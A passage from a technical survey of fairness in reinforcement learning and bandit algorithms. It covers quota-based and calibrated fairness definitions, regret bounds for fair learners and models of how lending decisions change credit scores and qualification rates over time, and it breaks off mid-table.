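**Minimum selection rates** guarantee every arm a share of the choices. In Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, the rule is that arm $i$ must have received at least

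$$N_{i,t} \ge \lfloor r_i t \rfloor$$

selections after $t$ rounds, for every $t$. The brackets mean rounding down, and $r_i$ is a quota that someone sets in advance. Their example is a housing advertisement that earns more when men see it. With a quota of 30% for women, at least 30 of the first 100 displays must go to women, and at least 300 of the first 1,000. An earlier definition required the quota only in the long run, which allowed any amount of neglect at the start.

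This protects access regardless of merit. Reuel and Ma argue that this matters in practice because a robot that hands out tasks would otherwise learn who works fastest and overload that person, while the rest of the team lost motivation. The weakness is that the definition includes no method for setting the quotas. Patil and colleagues only require each quota to be below $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of arms, because they consider a larger guarantee unfair in itself. That reasoning assumes the arms have equal claims. If there were two groups and one made up 70% of the population, even the larger group could not be guaranteed half the displays.

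**Calibrated fairness** ties selection to merit, but not to average merit. As Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017) defined it in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, the learner must choose each arm with the probability that its reward would turn out to be the highest:

$$\pi(i) = \Pr\big(i = \arg\max_j r_j\big).$$

In their example, one arm always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.8. Meritocratic fairness, which forbids giving a worse arm a higher chance of being chosen than a better one, lets the learner choose the first arm every time. Calibrated fairness requires the learner to choose the second arm 40% of the time, because that is how often it gives the larger reward. This lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.92.

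The same rule applies to a lender that makes one loan a month and chooses between two groups, which repay 80% and 60% of the time. If the lender breaks ties at random, it must give 40% of the loans to the group that repays 60% of the time. Calibrated fairness protects good candidates in a group with a lower average, whereas meritocratic fairness protects the group with the higher average.

Liu, Radanovic and colleagues pair the definition with "smooth fairness", which requires similar selection probabilities for arms with similar reward distributions. Together, the two requirements can still allow an arm that is only slightly better to be selected every time. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0.99, calibration requires always selecting the first. Smooth fairness would rule this out only if the measure of similarity took into account how close the two rewards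 are. Most of the paper's results use total variation distance, which treats these two arms as completely different.

### Social groups and shared resources

Most of these measures come from problems of sharing a resource, which Gajane and colleagues class as non-societal fairness. Their survey includes the example of a wireless network in which connections that pass through more relay points get less capacity. The concern is that some connections get too little, regardless of who uses them.

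A measure designed for sharing can miss discrimination because impartiality and anonymity make its score independent of who receives which return. The score would be the same whether the large return under Q always went to men or went to men and women equally often. Conversely, a measure designed to detect discrimination can miss how little everyone receives, since demographic parity holds even when a lender refuses everyone.

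A developer can apply a welfare function to groups by treating each group as one "user" and entering its average return. The function then reflects gaps between groups, but not inequality within them. Equal shares may also be the wrong aim. Gajane and colleagues describe a study of vaccine allocation in which uniform distribution might be unfair because age and social contacts put some people at greater risk.

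### Whether the choices are arbitrary

Reuel and Ma's phrase "often arbitrary" seems too harsh for several of the papers that introduced the definitions. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer derive their definition from stated principles, Mandal and Gan derive theirs from axioms, and Liu, Radanovic and colleagues base theirs on specific objections to meritocratic fairness.

The complaint applies better to later papers that adopt these measures. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the minimum, the generalized Gini function and the product as popular measures, any of which its method could use. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) takes the product from a textbook and adds that other definitions could give more importance to equity. The product ranks returns of 2 and 5 (product 10) above returns of 3 and 3 (product 9), though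 not everyone would call the first pair fairer.

Even papers that justify a family of fairness measures seldom give a principled way to set its parameters. The three principles allow any positive, strictly decreasing Gini weights, but the decision in the example depends on whether the middle weight is above or below 2/9. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness* reports the same general criticism of alpha-fairness, that it is often unclear in advance which α suits an application.

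Reuel and Ma do not think Mandal and Gan's axioms provide the structured way of choosing that they ask for, and other work on axioms supports that view. Kim and colleagues use a family of measures called p-means:

$$f_p(u) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The p-mean family of welfare functions includes total return at p = 1, the product of returns in the limit as p approaches 0, and max-min fairness as p approaches minus infinity. With p = 1 − α, it ranks policies exactly as alpha-fairness does. According to cited results, only this family satisfies several standard axioms, including independence of scale.

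Those axioms allow a whole family of p-means because multiplying everyone's returns by the same factor does not change a p-mean's ranking. Mandal and Gan require the ranking to stay the same even when each user's returns are multiplied by a different factor, which leaves only the product. Axioms can therefore show the assumptions behind a measure, but somebody still has to decide which axioms suit the case.

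Reuel and Ma don't expect a general definition of fairness because they think the right one depends on context and compromise. The example supports them, since the measures conflict because they reflect different answers to a moral question, which more research on algorithms won't settle. Reuel and Ma suggest exploring "personalized fairness", in which users state what they expect. This would reduce reliance on the designer's view, but a system would still need a rule for handling conflicts between users' expectations.

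### Letting stakeholders compare definitions

Since 2024, several researchers have tried to help decision-makers choose a welfare function instead of choosing one for them. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, infer a decision-maker's welfare function from past choices. Someone who prefers returns of (1, 1) to (3, 0) cares about the worst-off, and enough such comparisons narrow down the value of p. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people if everyone has equal weight, but slightly faster than the number of people if the weights are unknown.

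The test used models of what 18 people involved in a food-donation service wanted, including donors, volunteers and staff. But the researchers generated the decisions from a welfare function they had chosen, so the test shows that the method can recover a known function, not what the charity considers fair. In one test, the function's parameter p was 2.72, and any value above 1 rewards inequality. A function learned from past decisions can reproduce a decision-maker's unfairness as easily as their ideals.

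Kim and colleagues instead compute a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p from minus infinity to 1. They tried this on data from an Indian maternal-health program, where health workers can telephone only some of the mothers each week. They compared scores with the best score from a fixed collection of policies they had already trained. One policy reached at least 92% of that score at every value of p they checked, and a set of two reached 98%. In three test settings, they never needed more than ten policies.

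A policy with a nearly optimal score can still give one person a much lower return than another policy would. In the three-user example, Q comes within about 10% of the best p-mean at every p, so a developer might keep only Q, but the second user gets 5 under Q and 12 under R. Stakeholders therefore need to see the returns of each user or group as well as the score. Kim and colleagues plot results by age and education.

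Other methods leave the choice until after training. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) trains policies with different balances of performance and several fairness notions, because stakeholders find it hard to specify the right balance beforehand. Siddique, Li and colleagues keep one trained policy and adjust its action probabilities with a separate model that estimates each action's effect on welfare. This makes it easier to change the fairness definition, but the system must report each user's reward separately. Because the method multiplies existing probabilities, it also has little effect on actions that the original policy almost never takes.

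*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) cites Kearns and Roth's argument that resolving such trade-offs requires people to state what fairness means and whose interests come first. The methods above help define fairness, but they start from a list of users, groups or objectives that someone has already chosen. If the list for a loan system contains only the bank and its current customers, no value of p will give weight to people the bank has never served.

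## Theorems: what a fair learner can guarantee

A developer who has chosen a fairness definition still has to train a learner that satisfies it, and at first the learner has almost no information about the people or options it chooses between. Most theorems about fair RL quantify the reward or time the learner loses as a result.

### Choosing fairly between unknown options

A learner that knew every option's value could obey meritocratic fairness at no cost, since always choosing the best option never favors a worse one. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proved that obeying it while still learning always has a cost. In their bandit version, the rule applies to every round $t$ and every pair of arms $i$ and $j$:

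$$\pi_t(i) > \pi_t(j) \quad \text{only if} \quad \mu_i > \mu_j.$$

Here $\pi_t(i)$ is the probability of choosing arm $i$ in round $t$, and $\mu_i$ is the arm's average reward. The learner must follow the rule in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small.

Their algorithm, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval around each arm's estimated reward. Suppose a lender chooses between three groups, and its intervals for their repayment rates are 70–80% for group A, 62–72% for group B and 55–65% for group C. The lender can be confident that A repays more often than C. But A and B might be equal, and so might B and C, and the lender may not favor one of two equal groups. It must therefore give all three groups the same chance. If more data narrow B's interval to 64–69%, A's interval no longer overlaps with any other. FairBandits then drops B and C permanently and lends only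 to A, which the definition allows.

With $k$ arms and $T$ rounds, the regret of FairBandits grows as $\sqrt{k^3 T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best possible rate without a fairness rule is $\sqrt{kT}$, so with ten arms the fair learner's bound is ten times as large. An unconstrained learner's average regret per round starts to fall below a constant after about $k$ rounds, while FairBandits takes about $k^3$ rounds.

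Joseph and colleagues proved that no fair algorithm can improve on $k^3$ rounds. Their proof uses arms whose average rewards differ by only about $1/(3k)$, with neighboring arms often exactly equal. Telling two neighbors apart takes about $k^2$ observations of an arm. Until then, the learner has to choose evenly among all $k$ arms, so this takes about $k^3$ rounds.

When the lender also sees each applicant's file, the number of rounds a fair learner needs depends on how the file relates to repayment. If the relation is linear, that number is polynomial in the number of features. It is exponential if applicants repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. Unconstrained learners find such lists easily, but a fair learner must be sure that two applicants differ before it may treat them differently, and with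 this kind of rule that can take exponentially many rounds.

### The chain of states

Jabbari and colleagues' *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* extended the rule to MDPs by comparing Q-values instead of immediate rewards. The change matters for the lender in the first example, whose loan to an applicant with a short record loses 2.5 this month but has a Q-value of 0.2. A rule about immediate rewards would forbid favoring that loan over a refusal. They gave three versions of the new rule, in which $P_t(a \mid s)$ is the learner's probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$:

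- **Exact fairness:** if $Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a')$, then $P_t(a \mid s) \ge P_t(a' \mid s)$.
- **Approximate-choice fairness:** if $Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a')$, then $P_t(a \mid s) \ge P_t(a' \mid s) - \alpha$. The learner may favor a worse action, but only by a margin of α in probability.
- **Approximate-action fairness:** if $Q^*(s,a) > Q^*(s,a') + \alpha$, then $P_t(a \mid s) \ge P_t(a' \mid s)$. The learner may favor a worse action by any margin, provided its Q-value is at most α lower.

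Each must hold in every round and every state, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

To show how exact fairness hinders learning, Jabbari and colleagues use a chain of $n$ states. In each state, one action moves the learner forward by one state and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 per step, except the last, whose reward may be either 0.5 or 1. If the last state's reward is 0.5, the two actions are equally good everywhere, and a fair learner must always choose between them with equal probability. If it is 1, moving forward is better everywhere. The learner has no evidence of which case holds until it reaches the last state, so until then it must choose each action with probability 1/2 at every step.

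With 30 states, the learner has to move forward 29 times in a row to reach the last one. If it chooses each action by tossing a coin, this takes $2^{30} - 2$ steps on average, or about 1.07 billion. An unconstrained learner needs 29 steps if it knows which action leads forward, and only 464 if it doesn't know and guesses wrong first in every state.

If there are $k$ actions and only one leads forward, the time grows as $k^n$. Approximate-choice fairness hardly helps, because it lowers the bound only to $(k/(1+k\alpha))^n$. With α = 0.1 and two actions, the learner is allowed to move forward 55% of the time, and the average wait in the 30-state chain is still about 75 million steps.

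Approximate-action fairness helps because it makes the bound depend on how far ahead the learner looks instead of on the number of states. The bound then grows roughly as $k^{1/(1-\gamma)}$. The learner must still choose evenly between two actions wherever either might be more than α better, but discounting shrinks the effect of distant rewards, so a difference that large can only come from rewards that are fairly close.

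| Discount factor γ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Two actions | Five actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,024 | about 9.8 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ |

These figures show only the scale, since the theorem covers discount factors above 0.9 and raises the expression to a power somewhat below 1. Jabbari and colleagues treat γ as a constant and consider this bound much milder than the first. That view is reasonable for a lender that plans about ten months ahead, but the bound offers little reassurance about long-term fairness, where the relevant effects may take years and γ has to be close to 1.

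They also built an algorithm, Fair-E³, that satisfies approximate-action fairness. In a state it has seldom visited, it acts at random, which is fair because it favors no action. After enough random runs from a state, it can estimate the Q-values there and counts the state as "known". It then discards actions clearly worse than the best one and plans with the rest, either to reach unknown states or to collect reward. Most faster algorithms explore by favoring the actions whose values are least certain, in case these are good. This breaks the fairness rule because those actions may be worse.

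The time Fair-E³ needs is polynomial in everything except $m = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Let ε be the permitted shortfall from the best policy, and $T^*_\epsilon$ the time the best policy takes to settle into its long-run behavior. If α = ε, the bound is

$$\tilde O\big(T^*_\epsilon \cdot n^5 m^{12} k^{m+5} / \epsilon^6\big).$$

For 30 states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and α = ε = 0.1, the bound is about 8 × 10²⁹ times $T^*_\epsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is too large to guarantee a usable learner, even for such a small problem. However, Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimize the bound, and the algorithm might finish much sooner.

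The fairness rule is weak, since choosing at random always satisfies it. It also permits what the paper calls "conditional discrimination", in which a firm hires from group A whenever A is better and tosses a coin whenever B is better. The rule's weakness makes the negative result stronger, because the result also applies to any stricter rule that includes this one, but it makes the guarantee for Fair-E³ less valuable.

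The rule is demanding because it covers the learning period. Jabbari and colleagues defend this by arguing that the people a system learns from can be badly mistreated, especially if learning takes long or never ends. They also saw no way to exempt even a small fraction of decisions without allowing discrimination against an equally small group. But the rule is a burden only during the learning period. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) describes the earlier paper as showing that meritocratic fairness is incompatible with maximizing utility. That overstates the earlier result, which is about how long learning takes.

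### Why welfare functions need a different method

Meritocratic fairness at least leaves the learner's objective alone. A welfare function replaces it, and this disables the equation on which most RL algorithms rely. The Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

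A planner can use this equation to work backward from the last step, because the best action in a state does not depend on how the learner reached it.

Suppose a server can handle one of two users in each of two rounds, and the state never changes. User 1 gains 3 when served and user 2 gains 2. To maximize total return, the server should pick user 1 in the second round, whatever happened in the first. To maximize the product of the two users' returns, it should pick the user it has not yet served, because serving each user once gives 3 × 2 = 6 and serving the same user twice gives zero. The best second action for the product therefore depends on the first action as well as the state. This is a problem for planning backward, which chooses the second action before the first is determined.

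One remedy is to add each user's earnings so far to the state, which gives the policy a memory but multiplies the number of states. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by applying the welfare function to average returns. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, $q_h(s,a)$, which is the probability that the learner is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Each user's average return is then a simple weighted sum:

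$$V_i = \sum_{h,s,a} r_{h,i}(s,a)\, q_h(s,a).$$

The fairness measures they use are concave, meaning that an extra unit of reward never counts for more as a user's total grows. Maximizing a concave function of such sums is a convex optimization problem, which standard software solves efficiently. Dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by the total for that state then gives the policy. In the example, if $x$ is the average number of rounds in which the server picks user 1, then $\log(3x) + \log(2(2-x))$ is largest at $x = 1$. The server could achieve this by tossing a coin in each round, but one user would then get nothing in half of all runs.

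When the environment is unknown, the algorithm estimates the rewards and transition probabilities, adds a margin for uncertainty, and plans for the most favorable case within that margin. It repeats this before every episode. After $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $N$ users, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the leading term of the regret is

$$C_F \cdot \tilde O\big(H^2 N S \sqrt{AK}\big).$$

The factor $C_F$ is $1/N$ for max-min fairness and $\epsilon^{-\alpha}$ for alpha-fairness, where ε is now a minimum return that every policy must give each user. Without such a minimum, the logarithm in proportional fairness could be minus infinity. If ε is 0.1, the factor rises from 10 at α = 1 to 1,000 at α = 3. Ju and colleagues write that it falls as α rises, but this is true only if ε is greater than 1.

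Mandal and Gan had proved a regret bound for the product of returns, which grows as $H^N$. The newer bound grows only as $NH^2$, but it is for the logarithm of the product, so Ju and colleagues do not treat the two as comparable. The newer method improves more clearly on computation, because the earlier one requires solving a problem with infinitely many variables.

Low regret of this kind limits the total shortfall in welfare across episodes, but individual episodes can still be unfair, and the earliest users can bear most of the shortfall. For settings where experimenting on users is unacceptable, Ju and colleagues also give a version that learns from stored data and assumes the worst about anything the data leave uncertain. Its guarantee is good only if the data cover the situations that the best fair policy would lead to.

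### Group constraints when the dynamics are unknown

*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the average returns of any two groups to differ by at most ε in every episode, including those in which the system is still learning, so it protects the first users as well. In its lending example, an episode is one applicant's series of loan applications, a group's return is the number of loans it gets, and the learner maximizes the bank's profit. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ, their algorithm never breaks the constraint, while its regret grows only as $\sqrt{K}$.

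The algorithm starts from a policy that the developer already knows to be fair by some margin. After each episode, it updates its estimates. For every pair of groups, it overestimates one group's return and underestimates the other's, then swaps the two. Among the policies that satisfy the fairness constraint in both cases, it picks the one with the highest overall return. Until the estimates are accurate enough to do this, it uses the starting policy.

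Satija and colleagues acknowledge that a known fair policy is a strong assumption, but a learner without one could be unfair in its first episode. For lending, they suggest approving everyone, which treats both groups equally but can be expensive. At the interest rate in the earlier example, a loan of 100 to someone with an even chance of repaying loses 35 on average. The part of the regret bound that covers this starting phase grows as $H^5 |Z|^5 |S|^3 |A|$, where $|Z|$ is the number of groups and $|S|$ here counts the states within a group. With 12 decisions per applicant, two groups, ten credit scores and two actions, this expression is about 16 billion, when one decision earns at most 1. The bound is even larger if the starting policy only narrowly satisfies the fairness constraint.

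In a simulated lending test, the algorithm performed well with almost no constraint violations. A simpler learner that treated its estimates as correct lost very little reward but violated the constraint many times. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the method to several tasks. Its bound on the number of episodes spent on the starting policy rises in proportion to the number of tasks.

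The guarantee also requires that the algorithm observe each person's group, that the group stay fixed during an episode, and that the number of states be finite. Unlike Wen and colleagues' earlier analysis of lending, it allows the groups' circumstances to evolve differently, so a refusal can harm one group more than another. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm can also satisfy the constraint by making the better-off group worse off.

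In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023), the state is the whole population's distribution of features, qualifications and groups, rather than a single applicant's record, and an action is the choice of a classifier. This allows constraints on the population itself, such as equal shares of qualified people in both groups. Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, keeps both its regret and its cumulative disparity above the permitted level within a bound that grows as $H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe the state and action. The average excess disparity per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving its bound takes four times as many episodes.

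This is a weaker guarantee than zero violations. Yin and colleagues add up the shortfalls in fairness over all episodes before comparing the sum with zero, so an unusually fair episode can cancel an unfair one. Their regret also compares the learner with the best policy from the state in which each episode begins. If the same population continues from one episode to the next, an early mistake that impoverishes a group lowers the standard for every later episode, and the regret omits the lasting harm. Jabbari and colleagues' measure is stricter in this respect, because it compares the states the learner visits with those the optimal policy would visit.

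L-UCBFair assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin, although the learner doesn't have to know that policy. It also assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the $d$ features, and that similar classifiers have similar effects. Yin and colleagues say such assumptions often fail in the real world. They also tested a deep RL method that has no guarantee.

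The "restless" bandit falls between bandits and full MDPs: each arm has a state that changes whether or not the learner picks it. For this case, *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (2023) gives an algorithm whose total lost reward and total fairness violations both grow more slowly than the number of time steps.

### Lower bounds and the price of fairness

The guarantees for welfare functions and group constraints are upper bounds, so they do not show how much of the loss is unavoidable, a question Gajane and colleagues raised. Theory has largely answered that question for learners without fairness rules. Li and Tsuchiya (2026) closed one of the remaining gaps in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* with an algorithm whose regret over $T$ episodes matches the lower bound of $H\sqrt{SAT}$ up to logarithmic factors,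 even if an opponent chooses the losses.

That bound grows with the square root of the number of states, while Ju and colleagues' bound grows linearly. With 100 states, the difference is a factor of ten. Fairness cannot explain all of this difference, because at α = 0 the task is ordinary RL and their bound still grows linearly with the number of states. At least in that case, the excess comes from the algorithm or the proof.

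*Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for sharing resources over time. It proves that no policy's average regret can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, and gives an algorithm that achieves this rate. The limit is the same for every $\alpha \ge 0$, so stronger aversion to inequality does not slow the rate.

Individual fairness is different. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, studied a learner with two actions that must treat similar people with similar probabilities in every round. They proved upper and lower bounds that match, up to logarithms, when the distance between two people is the sum of the differences in their features. With $d$ features, the regret grows as

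$$\sqrt{T} + T^{(d-2)/(d-1)},$$

where the second term applies only from $d = 4$.

Without the fairness rule, the learner only has to find the line between people who should get one action and people who should get the other. The rule forbids a sudden switch at that line, so the learner has to change its action probabilities gradually on either side. The best way to do this depends on how many people are near each part of the line, so the learner has far more to learn. If we ignore constants and logarithms, reducing the average loss per decision to 0.1 takes about 100 decisions without the rule, compared with about 1,000 under the rule for four features and a billion for ten. The loss under the rule is measured against the best fair policy, so it is in addition to any reward permanently lost to fairness.

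Xue and colleagues assume that one person's treatment does not affect who comes next. *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions*, by contrast, allows past actions to change later rewards in an unknown way. It shows that regret must then grow as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, and it gives an algorithm that achieves this rate. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the usual $\sqrt{T}$.

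Two other papers from 2026 bound the number of observations needed to identify the best option. In *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (2026), the experimenter must guarantee minimum shares of the trials, which multiplies the number of observations by at most $1/q_{\min}$, where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest guaranteed share. With a minimum of 5%, the experiment needs at most 20 times as many observations. This bound is a poor guide to the effect of stricter minimums, because it falls as the guaranteed share rises, while the number of observations actually needed cannot fall. *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (2026) gives a lower bound on the observations needed to find the best policy among those that serve every subgroup acceptably.

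Fairness can greatly reduce returns even when the decision-maker has nothing left to learn. Jabbari and Wang consider a lender that knows how loans affect credit scores and must keep the gap between two groups' average scores below a limit. In a single round, the lender can lose almost all of its profit as the limit approaches zero, even if the groups start out nearly identical. Over many rounds, the loss can be small if the lender first lends to people whose scores a loan is likely to raise.

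None of these results gives a lower bound for learning under a group constraint in an MDP with unknown transitions, the problem closest to the lender's. Without one, nobody can yet say how much of the guaranteed loss a better algorithm would remove.

### From the model to a real environment

The lower bounds describe worst cases. Jabbari and colleagues built their chain so that no state indicates what is at the end. In a real loan market, early repayments probably reveal something about later ones, and a fair learner might need far fewer than a billion steps. The theorem doesn't establish how common such chains are, and a developer would already have to know the environment to rule one out.

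A positive guarantee holds only if the environment fits the model. If a lender's state contains the credit record but not whether the applicant's employer is about to close, the next state depends on something the model leaves out, and confidence intervals calculated from past applicants may not contain the true repayment rates. Satija and colleagues' "zero violation" guarantee could then fail even if the proof is correct. More data doesn't necessarily help if it still omits the missing variable.

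The environment may also change during learning. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) assumes that the dynamics are known and fixed, and defends this assumption for short periods, such as while a bureaucratic rule is in force. If the dynamics change, the developer has to update the policy. There may also be no policy that meets the chosen constraint, in which case the developer has to reconsider the goal.

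Even a correct model requires data that a real institution may be unable to collect. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), existing algorithms for long-term fairness need either known dynamics or random exploration during learning. A bank may neither know the dynamics nor be allowed to experiment. Gohar and colleagues add that privacy laws can limit access to demographic data. An algorithm like Satija and colleagues' cannot check its constraint without that data. Gohar and colleagues also give RL's need for data as one reason it is often unsuitable for real use.

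The theorems guarantee fairness only relative to the reward the learner is given. In Jabbari and colleagues' hiring example, the better applicant is the one who adds more to the firm's long-term productivity, as the firm measures it. If managers rate women's work lower than equal work by men, a learner can satisfy exact fairness and still favor men in every round.

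## Population models: how decisions change the people decided about

The theorems cover broad classes of environments, so they show little about how a particular fairness rule affects the people it is meant to help. Population models address this question. Researchers specify how people change after a decision, impose a fairness rule and calculate its effect on each group. In some lending models, the lender already knows everyone's chance of repaying. Any harm then comes from how the population responds, so faster learning would not prevent it.

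### Delayed effects of a loan

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modeled a single round of lending. In their experiment, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the average effect of a loan on the score is

$$\Delta = 75\rho - 150(1-\rho) = 225\rho - 150.$$

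A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if ρ, their chance of repaying, is above 2/3. A loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying lowers their score by 15 points on average, even though they will probably repay.

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at a ρ of 80%. A bank that maximizes profit therefore lends only to people whose scores will rise on average. Liu and colleagues proved that such a bank never lowers a group's mean score, provided its break-even point is higher than the borrower's. But it refuses people whose ρ is between 67% and 80%, who would benefit from a loan. A fairness rule can help by getting the bank to lend to these people, but it can do harm if the bank also lends to people well below 67%.

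Suppose group A, the disadvantaged group, has the following members:

| Share of group A | Chance of repaying | Average score change from a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 |
| 20% | 70% | +7.5 |
| 60% | 50% | −37.5 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to the top 20%, and the group's mean score rises by 10.5 points. Lending to 40% raises it by 12 points, the maximum. Each further loan reduces this gain, which reaches zero when the bank lends to 72%. Lending to more than 72% leaves the mean lower than it was before any loans. Liu and colleagues call the graph of the change in mean score against the share of the group that gets loans the outcome curve.

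Demographic parity can help a large minority group and harm a small one. It requires one approval rate for both groups, and the bank picks the most profitable rate. Suppose 80% of the majority group, B, have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. If the minority group, A, makes up 30% of applicants, the most profitable shared rate is 40%, and A's mean score rises by 12 points. If A makes up 10%, the most profitable rate is 80%, and A's mean score falls by 3 points, because the bank loses less by making bad loans to a small group than by turning away good customers in B.

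Equal opportunity has the same effect on A as parity when A makes up 30% of applicants. When A makes up 10%, the bank lends to about 85% of A under equal opportunity, and A's mean falls by nearly 5 points. Which rule is safer reverses in other populations, and Liu and colleagues conclude that neither is always safer. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the unconstrained bank approves fewer people in that group but already reaches a larger share of its members who would repay.

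Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with separate score distributions and repayment rates for Black and white people. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score. Equal opportunity and unconstrained lending changed it by about the same amount, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three policies lowered the mean. The bank then needs a 91% chance of repayment, so it approves fewer people in both groups and parity requires fewer risky loans.

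The case for a fairness rule is stronger if the bank underestimates how many people in group A would repay, because it then lends them too little. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank maximizes group A's mean score subject to a limit on lost profit. But this requires a good estimate of how loans change scores.

The assumption about refusals matters as much. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that a refused application lowers a score far less than a default does. *FairSense* (2025), a framework for analyzing long-term fairness, considers refused applicants who apply elsewhere and lose points with each inquiry. If a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points in total, a loan is better for the applicant than a refusal whenever ρ is above 4/9, or 44%. In the example where A makes up 10% of applicants, with the effects of loans unchanged, A's mean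 score then falls by 29.5 points without a fairness rule but by 13 under parity, so parity now protects the group.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* uses this 50-point penalty with the same kind of credit data to test whether a fairer policy can also benefit the lender. The lender minimizes a weighted sum of its own losses and the refusal rate of the worse-off group. It chooses its policy using current data, then applies that policy to the population its loans and refusals have changed. In the simulation, for every weight on fairness below about 0.19, some fairer policy was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. At 0.19, the score that Black applicants needed fell from about 655 to 580, while the score that white applicants needed stayed the same. The lender benefits because borrowers who repay become more profitable customers, and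 it can refuse the others next time. The lender in the first example gained from lending to an applicant with a short record for the same reason.

This result depends on how the lender measures fairness. If it minimizes the gap between the two groups' refusal rates, it also refuses more white applicants, and in the simulation its losses were lowest with no weight on fairness. How the lender measures its own success also matters. In another test, scores could fall after a default but never rise. Lending to more Black applicants then improved the lender's accuracy, because more of them defaulted, their scores dropped, and refusing them the next time counted as correct. Better accuracy after deployment therefore doesn't show that borrowers are better off.

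### Many rounds, and people who adapt or leave

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes simulations in which D'Amour and co-workers extended the lending model to many rounds. People can apply again, and each repayment or default changes their group's average score, while the bank sets its thresholds using the loans it has already made. The researchers also simulated college admissions and the allocation of attention. Across the three environments, they found that a single-step analysis gives an incomplete picture of long-term effects.

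One of the lending results is that a bank that meets equal opportunity in every round may still fail it over the whole period. Suppose the bank approves 50% of would-be repayers in both groups in the first round and 90% in the second. If group A has 80 would-be repayers in the first round and 20 in the second, the bank approves 58 of the 100. If group B has 20 and then 80, the bank approves 82.

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, studied where such a process ends up. Their model is a partially observed MDP, in which the decision-maker sees only an imperfect sign of the true state. The true state is whether a person is qualified, for instance able to repay, and the bank sees only a feature such as a credit score. In every round, the bank maximizes its immediate profit subject to a fairness rule. People then become qualified, stay qualified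 or lose their qualification, with probabilities that depend on their group and the bank's decision. If $\alpha_t$ is the share of a group that is qualified in round $t$, then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = g_0(1-\alpha_t) + g_1\alpha_t,$$

where $g_0$ is the share of unqualified people who become qualified and $g_1$ the share of qualified people who remain so. Both shares depend on whom the bank accepts. At an equilibrium, α no longer changes. Zhang and colleagues proved that at least one equilibrium exists under mild conditions, and they compared fairness rules in cases with exactly one.

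The effect of a rule depends on how people respond to being accepted. Acceptance may give them resources that help them become or stay qualified, which the paper calls the "leg-up" effect. It may also give them less reason to make an effort (the "lack of motivation" effect).

A simplified example shows the difference. In group B, an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 0.4 after acceptance and 0.2 after refusal. A qualified person stays qualified with probability 0.9 after acceptance and 0.7 after refusal. In group A, all four probabilities are 0.1 lower. If the bank accepts a share $p$ of a group, regardless of who is qualified, the qualification rate settles at $0.4 + 0.4p$ in group B and $0.2 + 0.4p$ in group A. In the lack-of-motivation case, the probabilities for acceptance and refusal are swapped, and the rates become $0.8 - 0.4p$ in B and $0.6 - 0.4p$ in A. Without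 a fairness rule, the bank accepts 60% of B and 40% of A. Under demographic parity, it accepts 50% of each.

| Response to acceptance | Rule | Qualified in A | Qualified in B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | None | 36% | 64% | 28 |
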